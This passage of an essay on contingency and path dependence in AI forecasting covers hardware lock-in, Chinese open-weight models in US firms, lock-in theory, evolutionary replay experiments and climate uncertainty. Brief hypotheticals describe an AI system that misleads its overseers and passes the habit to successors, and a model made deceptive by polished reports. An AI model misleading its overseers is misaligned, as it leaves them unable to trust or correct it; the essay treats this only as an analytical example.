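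Capsule networks are a more recent case, designed to correct weaknesses in how ordinary image networks handle rotation and the arrangement of parts. They run reasonably well on general-purpose processors but very badly on the specialised chips that AI researchers mostly use. This makes them expensive to try, but it doesn't show that they would otherwise have beaten ordinary image networks. A fairer test would run a neglected design on suitable chips with well-written software, then compare it with the standard design at equal cost.

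Chip-making can prolong the lead of kinds of model that are already popular. Hooker estimated that a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. A chip pays for itself only if its use lasts more than three years, so manufacturers favour the kinds of model that people already run. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers, the design behind most large language models. Chips that suit transformers might lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several steps, even if diffusion would be better in the long run. Researchers have some influence over chips, for instance by writing algorithms for new hardware before it is widely available, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) proposes.

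The hardware lottery affects the arrival date of an Automated Coder most if transformers stop improving before anyone builds one. Developers would then need another design. If that design also needed new chips, Hooker's figures imply a delay of two or three years, unless AI had made chip design faster by then. If developers do build an Automated Coder with transformers, some untried design might still have led to one sooner, but forecasters cannot estimate how much sooner from the trend in transformers' abilities.

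### Chinese models in American companies

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees warned that American companies risk becoming dependent on Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, adapt and run. They said that removing the models later would take several years and cost taxpayers billions (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

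In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen use earlier technologies to show that replacement can take years and cost billions of dollars. Small American phone companies kept buying cheap equipment from the Chinese firms Huawei and ZTE after a 2012 warning, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen write that AI models are harder to trace than equipment and that replacing them "can take months of work".

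An estimate of months is also consistent with what DoorDash, a food delivery firm, told the committees. It estimated that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system but could abandon most of its other uses almost immediately, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on each, and a company that runs so many at once is not tied to any one of them. Firms also switch between American and Chinese models. The startup Lindy replaced Anthropic's models entirely with one from China's DeepSeek, as 中财网's *DoorDash等企业转用中国AI模型 大幅降低使用成本* (2026) reports. DoorDash has an interest in appearing independent, and the committee chairmen, who want these models kept out of federal contract work, have an interest in stressing the danger. Still, none of these examples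 involves a cost like that of replacing a telephone network.

Switching models could become more expensive as companies build more around a particular one. Airbnb's customised Chinese models already help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and the company can't recover what it spent customising them. However, a company can keep running a model it has downloaded even if the developer changes the terms for newer versions.

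Finding the models may be harder than replacing them. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. If many companies build on one base model, a habit that arose by chance in one training run can spread to all their products, which raises the correlation ρ between them. Fine-tuning may remove the habit, as the 164 conflicting examples did with the charter model, but customers who don't know a model's origin won't know which habits to test for.

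### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers effects that last far longer than any product. He takes his definition of lock-in from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of society becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability afterwards. The feature can keep changing after that, just as drawing from the Pólya urn continues after the first ten draws have locked in much of its outcome.

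To identify lock-in, one would have to compare what a fully informed observer could have predicted before and after the event. A fall in uncertainty is not enough to show lock-in, because uncovering a coin that has already landed also reduces uncertainty without locking anything in.

MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work people can, would make lasting control over society's values possible. Values have changed in the past partly because rulers die and cannot choose what their successors will believe, and because inventions, disasters and foreign rivals have upset their plans. A dominant power with AGI would have no rivals strong enough to interfere. It could train an AGI to enforce a constitution, keep copies of the AGI's weights in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions remained faithful. It could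 also design the preferences of new AIs, and its leaders might live indefinitely.

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or a takeover by AI. The first draw from the Pólya urn removes the same fraction of the variance in its outcome. Cutting the variance by a third narrows the standard deviation by only 18%, so on this estimate most of the future would remain open. The estimate is MacAskill's judgement, not a calculation. Checking it would require a way to score whole futures, and people with different values would disagree about how to do that.

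The main objection to the idea that early choices have lasting effects is that those effects fade. Civilisation has always been in flux, and almost nothing anyone did thousands of years ago has a predictable effect on how good life is now. MacAskill answers that civilisation could still settle into a stable state, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but eventually comes to rest. He adds that those who hold power temporarily can use it to stay in power longer. A world government secure for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40.

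Whether that works depends on the risk at each stage. With a 90% chance of surviving every stage, the government has a 35% chance of lasting ten stages, or about 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, or about 10 million years. Its influence would still fade, but slowly. If the risk of failure instead starts at 10% and halves with each stage, the chance of lasting forever is 81%. The argument therefore requires power to become more secure at each stage, even as the stages get longer. Past regimes are poor evidence either way, since all relied on mortal people, but attempts to build something permanent have a long record of failure.

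To guide decisions, an effect must also be predictable. A chance meeting might change the next thousand years, but nobody would have a reason to arrange or prevent it if they couldn't foresee that effect. MacAskill therefore asks for effects that change the expected value of the future.

### What could be measured

Switching costs are the most practical thing to measure first. A company could replace a model in part of a live system and record the hours of work and any loss of quality, which would be more reliable than an estimate. Whether a switch is worthwhile also depends on how long the benefit lasts. A rival model that saves $100,000 a month justifies a $1 million switch if the advantage lasts a year, but not if the current supplier catches up in six months. Rapid progress can therefore keep customers with their current supplier even when switching costs are modest.

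Market shares over time are easy to collect but hard to interpret. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to 中财网, but one download can serve a single hobbyist or millions of customers. Spending figures would miss Airbnb and DoorDash, which paid the Chinese developers nothing for their models. The share of requests that each model handles would be more informative. Even a perfect record of these shares would not show whether a leader benefits from its lead or has the better product. A temporary price cut or a long outage would help distinguish these explanations. If customers who came for a discount stay after it ends, while otherwise similar customers who never got the discount do not come, the discount had a lasting effect.

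Researchers could track how fast the range of likely outcomes narrows by asking forecasters the same long-run question every few months, such as which design the leading models will use in 2035. In the Pólya urn, the average remaining variance halves by the second draw and halves again by the sixth. A similar early fall in forecasters' uncertainty would suggest that the choice was settling, or that forecasters were learning something already fixed. To help separate these explanations, researchers could also ask what forecasters would predict for 2035 if the leading design lost half its users tomorrow. Their answers should change a great deal if they think the design leads because it is popular, but hardly at all if they think it is simply better.

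## Contingency and events no forecast lists

Asking forecasters what would follow if the leading AI design lost half its users resembles a thought experiment by the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould. In his 1989 book *Wonderful Life*, Gould imagined rewinding the tape of life to a point in the distant past, erasing everything after it and letting it run again. He expected a radically different history each time.

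Gould's main example was the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, when many new kinds of animal appeared and only a few survived an apparent mass extinction. One survivor was *Pikaia*, the first known chordate and possibly an ancestor of all vertebrates. Gould thought survival was more like a lottery among equally well adapted forms, in which case many replays of evolution would contain no humans. If the survivors were instead better adapted than the rest, the same animals should survive in every replay.

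### Two ways to replay the tape

Gould described the replay inconsistently, and John Beatty showed in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006) that the two descriptions involve different kinds of contingency. In some passages the tape restarts from exactly the same point and the outcome still differs, which Beatty calls unpredictability. In others Gould changes a small early event before replaying the tape, and that change leads to a different outcome, which Beatty calls causal dependence.

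A marble at the bottom of a bowl could have rolled there from anywhere inside the rim, so its final position shows no causal dependence on where it started. Whale anatomy does depend on its history. Like fish, whales have no legs, but they descend from four-legged animals and still have a small pelvis that natural selection has not completely removed.

Unpredictability roughly matches run-to-run variance, and causal dependence roughly matches path dependence. The marble in the bowl has neither. If someone keeps shaking the bowl, the marble's position becomes unpredictable but still doesn't depend on where it started. If the bowl has two hollows and nobody shakes it, the starting point determines which hollow the marble settles in.

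The match fails in three places, one of which is the meaning of "the same starting point". Replaying a training run with the same seed and the same arithmetic gives the same result. Researchers see variation only when they change the seed, which changes the starting point if the seed counts as part of it. Beatty came to think that unpredictability requires real indeterminism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Macroevolution*. The philosopher Derek Turner disagrees, arguing that coin tosses are random in the sense that heads come up about half the time in a long series, even if physics fully determines each toss. Turner's view suits training runs better, since developers normally pick seeds without knowing what results they will produce.

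Chance can also produce both kinds of contingency. Beatty notes that random mutations make evolution unpredictable and also leave populations with different variants for natural selection to act on later. Similarly, a chance event caused by the random seed can affect the rest of a run, as the first draw from the Pólya urn does, and still count as run-to-run variance.

Beatty defines an outcome as causally dependent on an earlier state if, without that state, the outcome would not have happened or hardly could have. Path dependence requires less: in the invented example, polished reports make a deceptive model much more likely, but a model can become deceptive without them.

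In a later essay, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, Beatty argues against altering the past by hand. Removing *Pikaia* and replaying the tape would show what followed from its survival, but not whether it survived by luck. To learn that, one has to replay the tape repeatedly from before the extinction and count how often *Pikaia* survives. The same applies to the committee vote in *AI 2027*, which has an ending for each result. The endings describe the effect of the vote, δ in the earlier formula, but give no information about q, the probability that the vote goes one way. Estimating q would mean replaying events from before the vote.

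### Runs, developers and states

Turner thinks Gould was mainly concerned with chance in which species or larger groups survive, not with chance mutations within a population. Suppose an extinction spares five of 20 equally fit body plans at random. Every replay ends with five survivors, but which five is almost impossible to predict. Each body plan has a 25% chance of surviving, and any given set of five survives together in only one replay out of 15,504 on average.

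There is little evidence for such lotteries. *The Neo-Gouldian Argument for Evolutionary Contingency* points out that Gould never explicitly justified the claim that survival was random, and suggests mass extinctions as the most plausible case. Biologists have also reclassified many of the strangest Cambrian fossils as relatives of familiar groups such as arthropods, so Cambrian animals may have been less varied than Gould believed.

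Beatty and Turner may not really disagree. McConwell and Currie argue in *Gouldian Arguments & the Sources of Contingency* that a claim of contingency should name both the pattern that could have been different and the process responsible. Mutation, for instance, may explain why two populations of bacteria differ without explaining why one major group of animals outlived another. Merely showing that life's history is contingent doesn't count against natural selection, because selection itself depends on history. For example, three-colour vision could not have spread among primates through selection if parents could not have passed it on.

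For AI, the natural levels at which to look for contingency are the training run, the developer and the state. A run's results vary with its random seed. A developer's fortunes vary with its funding, staff and choice of methods, and competition sorts developers somewhat as extinction sorts lineages. At the level of the state, elections, wars and laws can affect every developer in a country at once.

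These levels affect the date of the first Automated Coder very differently. Suppose five developers are equally far along and each has an independent 10% chance of losing a year to an accident. The chance that all five lose the year is one in 100,000, so such accidents hardly delay the first Automated Coder. But if there is a 10% chance that governments stop all five for a year, the chance of a delay is also 10%. Measuring the variance between seeds, however precisely, reveals nothing about that risk. McConwell and Currie similarly doubt that laboratory replays with bacteria can reveal much about the fate of whole lineages.

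An outcome also looks more contingent when it is described in more detail. Primates and some marsupials, including the quokka, evolved three-colour vision separately, which suggests that a replay of evolution might well produce it again. But the details may differ. At least one of the marsupials seems to use a different range of pigments, and finding ripe fruit may explain the primates' colour vision, whereas the quokka eats grass and leaves. Similarly, "some AI does all of a developer's coding" would come true in many more replays than "a transformer from one particular company does it in 2028". Forecasters can make nearly any outcome look inevitable by describing it loosely enough, so they should fix the description before judging how contingent the outcome is.

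### Would it have happened anyway?

A definition from MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The significance, persistence, contingency framework*, takes time into account. It asks how much of a state of affairs' duration is attributable to the event that brought it about. If the state lasts for T years after the event, and would have existed for an expected T₀ of those years without it, then

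contingency = (T − T₀) / T.

Suppose one company builds an Automated Coder in 2028, a rival would otherwise have built one in 2030, and people go on using such systems until 2078. T is 50 years and T₀ is 48, so the contingency is 4%. An Automated Coder exists in 2029 only because of the first company, but one would exist in 2040 either way, so only the timing is contingent.

Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, gives a similar contrast from history. If Robert Millikan had not measured the charge of the electron, someone else would have measured the same charge later. But if Hitler had not been in power, there might have been no war in 1939, and a later war would have begun with different armies and perhaps unfolded differently.

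MacAskill and colleagues multiply contingency by two other quantities, persistence (how long the state lasts) and significance (its average value per year). In the example, this gives 50 × 0.04 = 2 years' worth of value, as one would expect from bringing something forward by two years. Jakob (2022), in *Visualizations of the significance*, concludes that if two equally valuable and lasting improvements are coming and someone can bring about only one today, it is better to choose the one that would otherwise arrive later.

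An AI's character can be far more contingent than its arrival. Suppose the 2028 system misleads its overseers and all its successors inherit the habit until 2078, a span of 50 years. Suppose also that, without the first company, the rival's system would have had a 50% chance of starting the same habit in 2030. The expected duration would then have been half of 48 years, or 24. The first company therefore adds 26 of the 50 years, so the habit's contingency is 52%.

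MacAskill and colleagues present their framework as a heuristic and accept that some situations call for a different one. The framework is hard to apply when nobody can describe what would have happened otherwise.

### What forecasters cannot conceive

Radical contingency, or dependence on events missing from a forecast, varies with the forecaster, since one forecaster may list an event that another omits. Forecasters sometimes leave out an event on purpose, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes that no government orders a slowdown. They can add such events back, but they can't add a possibility they have no concepts to describe.

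Virmajoki uses three debates in the philosophy of science to argue that such possibilities exist and are hard to find. One is about what the philosopher Kyle Stanford calls unconceived alternatives. Physics passed from Aristotle's mechanics to Descartes's, then Newton's, then today's. Stanford argues that at each stage the available evidence supported the later theories just as well as the accepted one, but nobody had thought of them yet. He infers that today's scientists are probably in the same position.

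The philosopher Stathis Psillos replies that modern theories are more precise and have passed harder tests, so the failures of older theories may be a poor guide. Stanford answers that today's scientists may be even worse at conceiving radical alternatives, because specialisation and the way research is funded make it risky to challenge accepted theories. His examples concern fundamental theories that lasted for generations, so they are better evidence about forecasts for the next century than for the next three years.

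Imagining alternative histories is only a partial remedy. The philosopher Luca Tambolo argues that people use the science they already accept to judge whether an alternative history of science is plausible, so the alternatives tend to resemble current science. Virmajoki extends the argument to the future, because people judge both past and future possibilities by the same beliefs about how much the world can vary. A team that writes 50 scenarios instead of five may therefore still base them all on its own assumptions.

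Some historians avoid wild speculation by considering only the alternatives that people at the time considered. Virmajoki objects that some physicists in the late nineteenth century expected only gradual improvements to their theories, but fundamental changes followed. Others dismiss any talk of a different but equally successful science until someone builds one. Applied to the future, that standard is too strict to be useful, because people would have to bring about a possibility before they could take it seriously. But it does show why a lack of convincing alternatives is weak evidence that there are none.

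### Does this make long-range forecasts worthless?

A sceptic could turn these limits into an argument against all long-range forecasting:

1. Some possibilities are beyond what forecasters can now conceive.
2. Over a long period, at least one of them will probably occur and change the outcome.
3. Nobody can give a probability to something they cannot conceive.
4. A forecast that omits such possibilities, with no probability for them, is worthless.

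Stanford's examples make premise 1 hard to deny, even if Psillos is right that the problem has become smaller.

Whether premise 2 holds depends on the period and the question. If events that nobody has thought of and that change the answer occur at a rate of 2% a year, the chance of at least one is 10% over five years and 64% over 50. An unforeseen event can also leave the answer unchanged, because different paths can lead to the same outcome. Such events are less likely to change the answer to a question about broad outcomes than to one about a particular company or design.

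Premise 3 fails to distinguish between giving a probability to each possibility forecasters haven't conceived, which they can't do, and giving one to the whole group, which they may be able to do. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) observe that people seem to learn which situations are more likely to involve something they hadn't thought of. A doctor, for example, may expect more surprises from a new disease than from a broken arm. Some philosophers argue that a catch-all such as "something else" is too defective to have a probability. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson rejects that argument and holds that standard probability theory can accommodate new possibilities as people become aware of them. The sceptic is still right that forecasters can't tell from a probability for "something else" what the event would do.

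Premise 4 fails even if the effects are completely unknown. Let r be the reserve, the probability a forecaster leaves for "something else", and let p be the probability of an outcome if nothing unlisted happens. The overall probability must lie between

(1 − r)p and (1 − r)p + r.

With p = 70% and r = 20%, the range is 56% to 76%. With r = 60%, it is 28% to 88%, which is much less useful. The range is always as wide as the reserve, so the forecast loses value gradually as the reserve grows.

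A fairly large reserve for unlisted events can leave a decision unchanged. In the invented example, the risk of a deceptive model was 25% after candid reports and 55% after polished ones. With a reserve of 20%, the risk is between 20% and 40% after candid reports and between 44% and 64% after polished ones, so candid reports are still the better choice. The ranges overlap only when the reserve exceeds 23%. Even then, polished reports would be better only if unlisted events nearly always led to deception after candid reports and to honesty after polished ones.

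Dates need more care, because an unlisted event could prevent an Automated Coder from ever being built. If 20% of the probability is reserved for unlisted events, the true median must still lie between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the original forecast. The 90th percentile has no upper limit, since the unlisted events alone could leave a 20% chance that the AI never arrives. A forecaster who takes radical contingency seriously can therefore defend a median date much more easily than a date by which the AI is 90% likely to exist.

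### How large the reserve should be

The simplest way to estimate the probability of an unlisted outcome is to count how often unlisted outcomes happened before. *The “Other” Option*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, does this for the question of which basketball player will score the most points in a week. Over the first 18 weeks of the 2020–2021 season, the three best scorers led in five weeks, four weeks and one week, and other players led in the remaining eight. Someone who had listed only those three would have needed to reserve a probability of about 8/18, or 44%, for everyone else. With so few weeks, the true rate could be anywhere from about 22% to 69%. This is also an easy case, because every player was already known.

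The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed modern risk model of its kind, predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of operation of a commercial nuclear reactor. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a total of 15,080 years and had three such accidents, about four times the predicted rate. Three is a small number, but if the predicted rate had been correct, the chance of three or more would have been about 4%. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, attribute two of the three accidents to causes the model did not cover: inadequate instruments at Three Mile Island and operator errors at Chernobyl.

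Benjamin and colleagues made similar comparisons for spacecraft. If the total risk is K times the known risk, unknown or underestimated causes account for 1 − 1/K of the total.

| System | K | Share from unknown or underestimated causes |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket, first flights | 1 | 0% |
| Atlas rocket, first flights | 3 | 67% |
| Nuclear reactors, to 2012 | 4 | 75% |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | 5 | 80% |
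| Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first flights | 10 | 90% |

Engineers based Delta on an existing rocket and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, whereas the Soviet Union developed Soyuz and Molniya under extreme time pressure. New or rushed projects therefore seem to need a larger reserve. AI developers work on new technology and compete with one another, so their situation seems closer to that of Soyuz than Delta, though nobody has calculated K for AI.

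The last column gives shares of a risk, so it can't be used directly as a reserve. If a model puts the risk of an accident at 1% and K is 4, the total risk is 4% and the reserve should be three percentage points. K also includes dangers that people knew about but underestimated. Engineers knew before the Challenger disaster, on the Shuttle program's 25th flight, that the rubber seals in the boosters could fail in the cold. Much of the Shuttle's K therefore reflects parameter uncertainty rather than radical contingency. The values for rockets are rougher still, because they depend on how the early failure rate is calculated.

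People who rely on intuition to decide how much probability to reserve for unlisted events tend to reserve too little. *Fault trees*, a 1978 study by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, showed people diagrams that sort the ways something can go wrong into branches, and found that they were quite insensitive to what the researchers had left out.

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues measured the effect by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same options plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" averaged 50% on the short list. On the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities, added up to 69%,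 and the average for gastroenteritis was 16%, down from 31% on the short list.

The longer list was not necessarily more accurate. In another test, Redelmeier and colleagues asked each of 52 doctors to estimate the probability of one of four possible outcomes for a heart patient, from death in hospital to survival for more than ten years. The average estimates added up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in published records. Naming a possibility can therefore lead people to overestimate its probability. A forecaster who splits "something else" into a dozen vivid events should check the total against past frequencies.

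One can also check whether a forecaster's reserves have been the right size. If someone leaves 5% for "something else" in each of 200 independent forecasts, about ten should end that way. If 30 do, the reserves were too small. Short records are much less informative, because after 20 forecasts with no surprises, the true rate could still be as high as 14%.

This check doesn't work for the date question. A forecast that covers every year, plus the possibility of "never", has no "other" option, so an unforeseen event shows up only as an early or late date. Forecasters could instead list in advance the causes of delay or acceleration they had allowed for. When a date fell outside their 90% range, someone else could judge whether the main cause was on the list. If it was, that would suggest they had misjudged its probability or size. The list has to be written beforehand because once people know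 what caused a delay, they may find it hard to believe that nobody had thought of it.

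## Experiments that separate chance from history

Biologists can replay evolution on a small scale with bacteria, but nobody can rerun the AI industry's history to check whether a delay was bad luck. Biologists can freeze a population and revive it years later, much as developers resume a training run from a checkpoint, and they can grow many populations side by side. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) reviews many small-scale attempts to carry out Gould's thought experiment of replaying the history of life. In a parallel replay experiment, researchers let identical populations evolve under identical conditions and measure how far they diverge. In a historical difference experiment, researchers move populations with different histories to the same new conditions and measure whether the old differences last.

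A parallel replay, like training a model with several seeds, can reveal rare successes without explaining them. In one experiment, 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolved for more than 65,000 generations, and only one gained the ability to grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen. Further replays showed that this success depended on particular earlier mutations. The 12 populations alone could not have shown that, because a single lucky mutation that needed no earlier ones would have produced the same count.

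### Twelve lineages with three copies each

In 1995 Michael Travisano and colleagues combined the two designs. As Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, describe it, the experiment began with 12 populations of *E. coli* that shared one ancestor and had evolved separately on glucose for 2,000 generations. Travisano's team founded three new populations from each of the 12 and grew all 36 for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. They measured fitness, which natural selection acts on strongly, and cell size, which it did not act on directly. They then estimated three effects:

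- **Adaptation** is the average change in a trait across all 36 populations.
- **Chance** is the variation among populations with the same founder.
- **History** is the variation among groups with different founders, beyond what chance within the groups would produce.

On maltose, history's effect on fitness fell to about a quarter of its initial size, and the effect of chance was not statistically significant. Much of history's effect on cell size remained. Selection had made the 12 lineages more alike in fitness, the trait that mattered for survival, but had much less effect on cell size.

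All 12 lineages came from the same ancestor and evolved under the same conditions, so what Travisano's team called history was the result of chance during the first 2,000 generations. The experiment therefore separates chance events before the move to maltose from those after it. A developer would similarly want to know whether a model's unwanted behavior arose in pretraining or fine-tuning, because repeating only the fine-tuning may not remove behavior that arose in pretraining.

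### Longer and more varied pasts

Travisano's team suspected that selection might not be able to erase the effects of a much longer history. Bundy and colleagues tested this with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ten populations evolved for an average of about 66,000 generations in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers took the most common program from each population at an early, a middle and a late point. Each of these 30 programs then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, for a total of 600.

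One new environment rewarded the 38 old functions and 38 new ones. History mattered as much as adaptation for final fitness there among populations with the longest past. The other environment rewarded only the new functions, and adaptation mattered far more than history even for those populations. Wagenaar and Adami had also found, in *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, that history mattered more when the old and new environments were similar. One likely reason is that old skills still earn rewards in a similar environment, so earlier differences in those skills still affect fitness. If training works the same way, fine-tuning on tasks close to the pretraining data should preserve more of the differences between pretrained models than fine-tuning on unfamiliar tasks.

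The strength of selection matters too. In *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, Santos-Lopez, Marshall and colleagues (2021) used six strains of a bacterium that causes drug-resistant infections. The strains had adapted to one antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, in different surroundings. The researchers grew three copies of each strain in rising doses of a second antibiotic, ceftazidime. After three days at a low dose, history explained 61.7% of the variation in resistance to ceftazidime, selection 30.7% and chance 7.6%. After 12 days, at a much higher dose, history's share had fallen to 31.4% and selection's had risen to 47.8%. When the team used a third antibiotic instead of ceftazidime, resistance to ciprofloxacin did not change on average, and history explained 75% of its variation.

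History's percentage share can fall because the effect of selection has grown, even if the strains are as far apart as before. Conditions also differed slightly between strains, because each received doses set relative to its own starting resistance. A developer who gave weaker models easier exercises would have the same problem, since the models' pasts would affect both their later training and their response to it.

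Smith, Smith and colleagues refined the original design in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* (2022) by separating old differences from recent ones. They took four natural strains of *E. coli* that had long evolved separately and made three extra versions of each by adding one known mutation. The 16 strains evolved for 2,000 generations on four kinds of food, with three copies of each combination, or 192 populations. Chance was significant in only one case. Both the natural strain and the added mutation affected how much fitness improved, by amounts that varied with the food.

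Among versions of the same natural strain, which had diverged only recently, the fitter ones improved less in 15 of 16 comparisons, so they tended to converge. Starting fitness did not predict improvement in this way across the four natural strains, whose differences were older. If AI models behave similarly, a developer could predict how small variations on one pretrained model will respond to fine-tuning, but would learn little from them about another company's model.

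History can affect even a strongly selected trait. Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, grew 16 populations of *E. coli* on four different foods (four populations per food) for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to one new environment for another 1,000. Populations from acetate ended up much fitter there than those from gluconate, although the two groups had been about equally fit when they arrived. The earlier food did not appear to affect which genes mutated after the move, but this result rests on only 31 mutations, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

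Plucain and colleagues chose the four foods, so their experiment also measures the lasting effect of a decision, which Travisano's could not. Differences among the four populations on each food show the effect of chance during the same period.

Some populations lose nearly all trace of their past. In *Beyond fixation*, populations that switched between two selection regimes came to resemble populations that had long been under the new regime, even in most of their genome. They probably converged because they already carried the genetic variants that each regime favoured, whereas a population grown from a single bacterium depends on new mutations.

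### Eight versions of a music market

Social processes are harder to repeat, but a website can run several copies of a small one. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people, mostly teenagers, listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. The site assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, which saw only the band and song names. Everyone else joined one of eight "worlds" and also saw how often earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds began with the same songs and no downloads.

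The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 7,149 and 7,192 people, or about 700 in each world. In the first version, participants saw the songs in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top, which made popularity much more conspicuous. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) gives the following figures for the eight worlds.

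| | Random grid | List sorted by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a visitor played the most popular song | about 20% | almost 50% |
| Chance that a visitor played a song of middling popularity | about 7% | about 5% |
| Gini coefficient of downloads | 0.28 to 0.42 | 0.45 to 0.56 |

The Gini coefficient measures inequality and would be 0 if every song had the same number of downloads. It was higher in every world with a sorted list than in any world with a random grid.

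Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's market share between two worlds, averaged over all pairs of worlds and all songs. Even without social influence, two worlds would differ by chance, typically by around six downloads per song in the first experiment, where songs averaged about 17 downloads per world. To estimate this chance variation, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed. In both experiments, the worlds differed significantly more than the halves did. The sorted list raised unpredictability by about half, although a difference that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

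Salganik's later account, in the *Create zero variable cost data* section of *Bit by Bit*, gives the example of the song "Lockdown", which came first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still limited the effect of luck, since the songs that the independent group liked best rarely did badly elsewhere, and the ones it liked least rarely did well.

Salganik and Watts repeated the sorted version with 2,930 older and more international participants. Outcomes again varied more with social influence than without it, but apparently less than among the teenagers. Each of these participants played about twice as many songs, so a good song was less likely to go unnoticed. Sites for sharing AI models also display download counts, and an early lead may help a model there too. But a company that tests ten models before building on one behaves more like the older participants, so luck should matter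 less.

Coco Krumme and colleagues later analyzed the same data and, according to MIT News, concluded that the site's layout may explain as much of the unpredictability as social influence does. People tend to start at the top of a list, whatever they think of other people's taste. Layout cannot explain the result from the random grid, where popularity had no effect on a song's position. For the sorted list, a ninth world with the same ordering but hidden counts would have helped separate the effect of layout from that of social influence.

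Comparing the worlds shows how much outcomes vary, but to identify the effect of a particular early event, researchers have to change something on purpose. *Leading the Herd astray*, a follow-up study with 12,207 people, inverted the songs' popularity and showed the false ranking to new visitors. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the market as a whole did not settle into the inverted order. This lasting effect of a false early lead is path dependence as defined earlier.

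### Why climate scientists run one model many times

Climate scientists are in a position closer to that of AI forecasters, since they want to predict a future that will happen only once. They rely on simulations and divide the variance of the projections into three parts. Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, write this as

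T = M + I + S,

where T is the total.

- **I, internal variability,** comes from chaotic fluctuations in the atmosphere and oceans. It corresponds to run-to-run variance.
- **M, model uncertainty,** comes from differences in how climate models respond to the same emissions. It reflects ignorance about how the real climate works, including parameter uncertainty.
- **S, scenario uncertainty,** comes from not knowing how much greenhouse gas people will emit. It resembles the decision term in the earlier formula.

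In projections of average global temperature, internal variability is the largest source of uncertainty at first. Model uncertainty is then the largest for much of the first half of the century, until scenario uncertainty exceeds it around 2050. Internal variability does not shrink in degrees, but the other two become larger. Chance could likewise account for much of the uncertainty in an AI forecast of next month's test score but hardly any in a forecast for 2040.

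With only one run of each climate model, researchers have to guess which variations are noise. An older method fits a smooth curve to the run and treats deviations from it as internal variability. But some natural fluctuations last for decades, so the curve follows them and the method counts them as effects of emissions. Lehner and colleagues found that the resulting error could be as high as 50% for regional quantities such as rainfall in the Sahel, compared with less than 20% for global averages. A forecaster who fits a smooth curve to one AI model per year could likewise mistake chance fluctuations for part of the underlying trend.

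The better method is to run the same climate model many times from slightly different starting conditions. The runs soon diverge because the system is chaotic, and their average reveals the response to emissions. If each model has n runs, the variance between the models' averages is

M + I/n.

A single run per model gives only the sum M + I, so the two terms can't be estimated separately. Lehner and colleagues used seven models with 16 to 100 runs each, so averaging each model's runs left between 1% and 6% of the internal variability.

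Running more simulations doesn't improve the estimate of S, because climate scientists assign no probabilities to their emissions scenarios. They calculate S from the scenarios they chose to simulate, so adding an extreme one would raise S even if nothing in the world had changed. The sum also leaves out interactions. Climate models may disagree more under high emissions than under low ones, and that extra disagreement belongs to M and S jointly. *A simple, coherent framework for partitioning uncertainty in climate predictions* (Yip, Ferro and colleagues, 2011) uses an analysis of variance that has a separate term for the interaction.

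### A nested analysis of variance

Analyzing the bacterial experiments requires a similar calculation. Suppose a developer tries four early training setups, trains three models from each with different seeds, and gives all 12 models the same test. The scores in this example are invented.

| Early setup | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 12 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 20 | 22 | 24 | 22 |
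| C | 11 | 13 | 15 | 13 |
| D | 19 | 21 | 23 | 21 |

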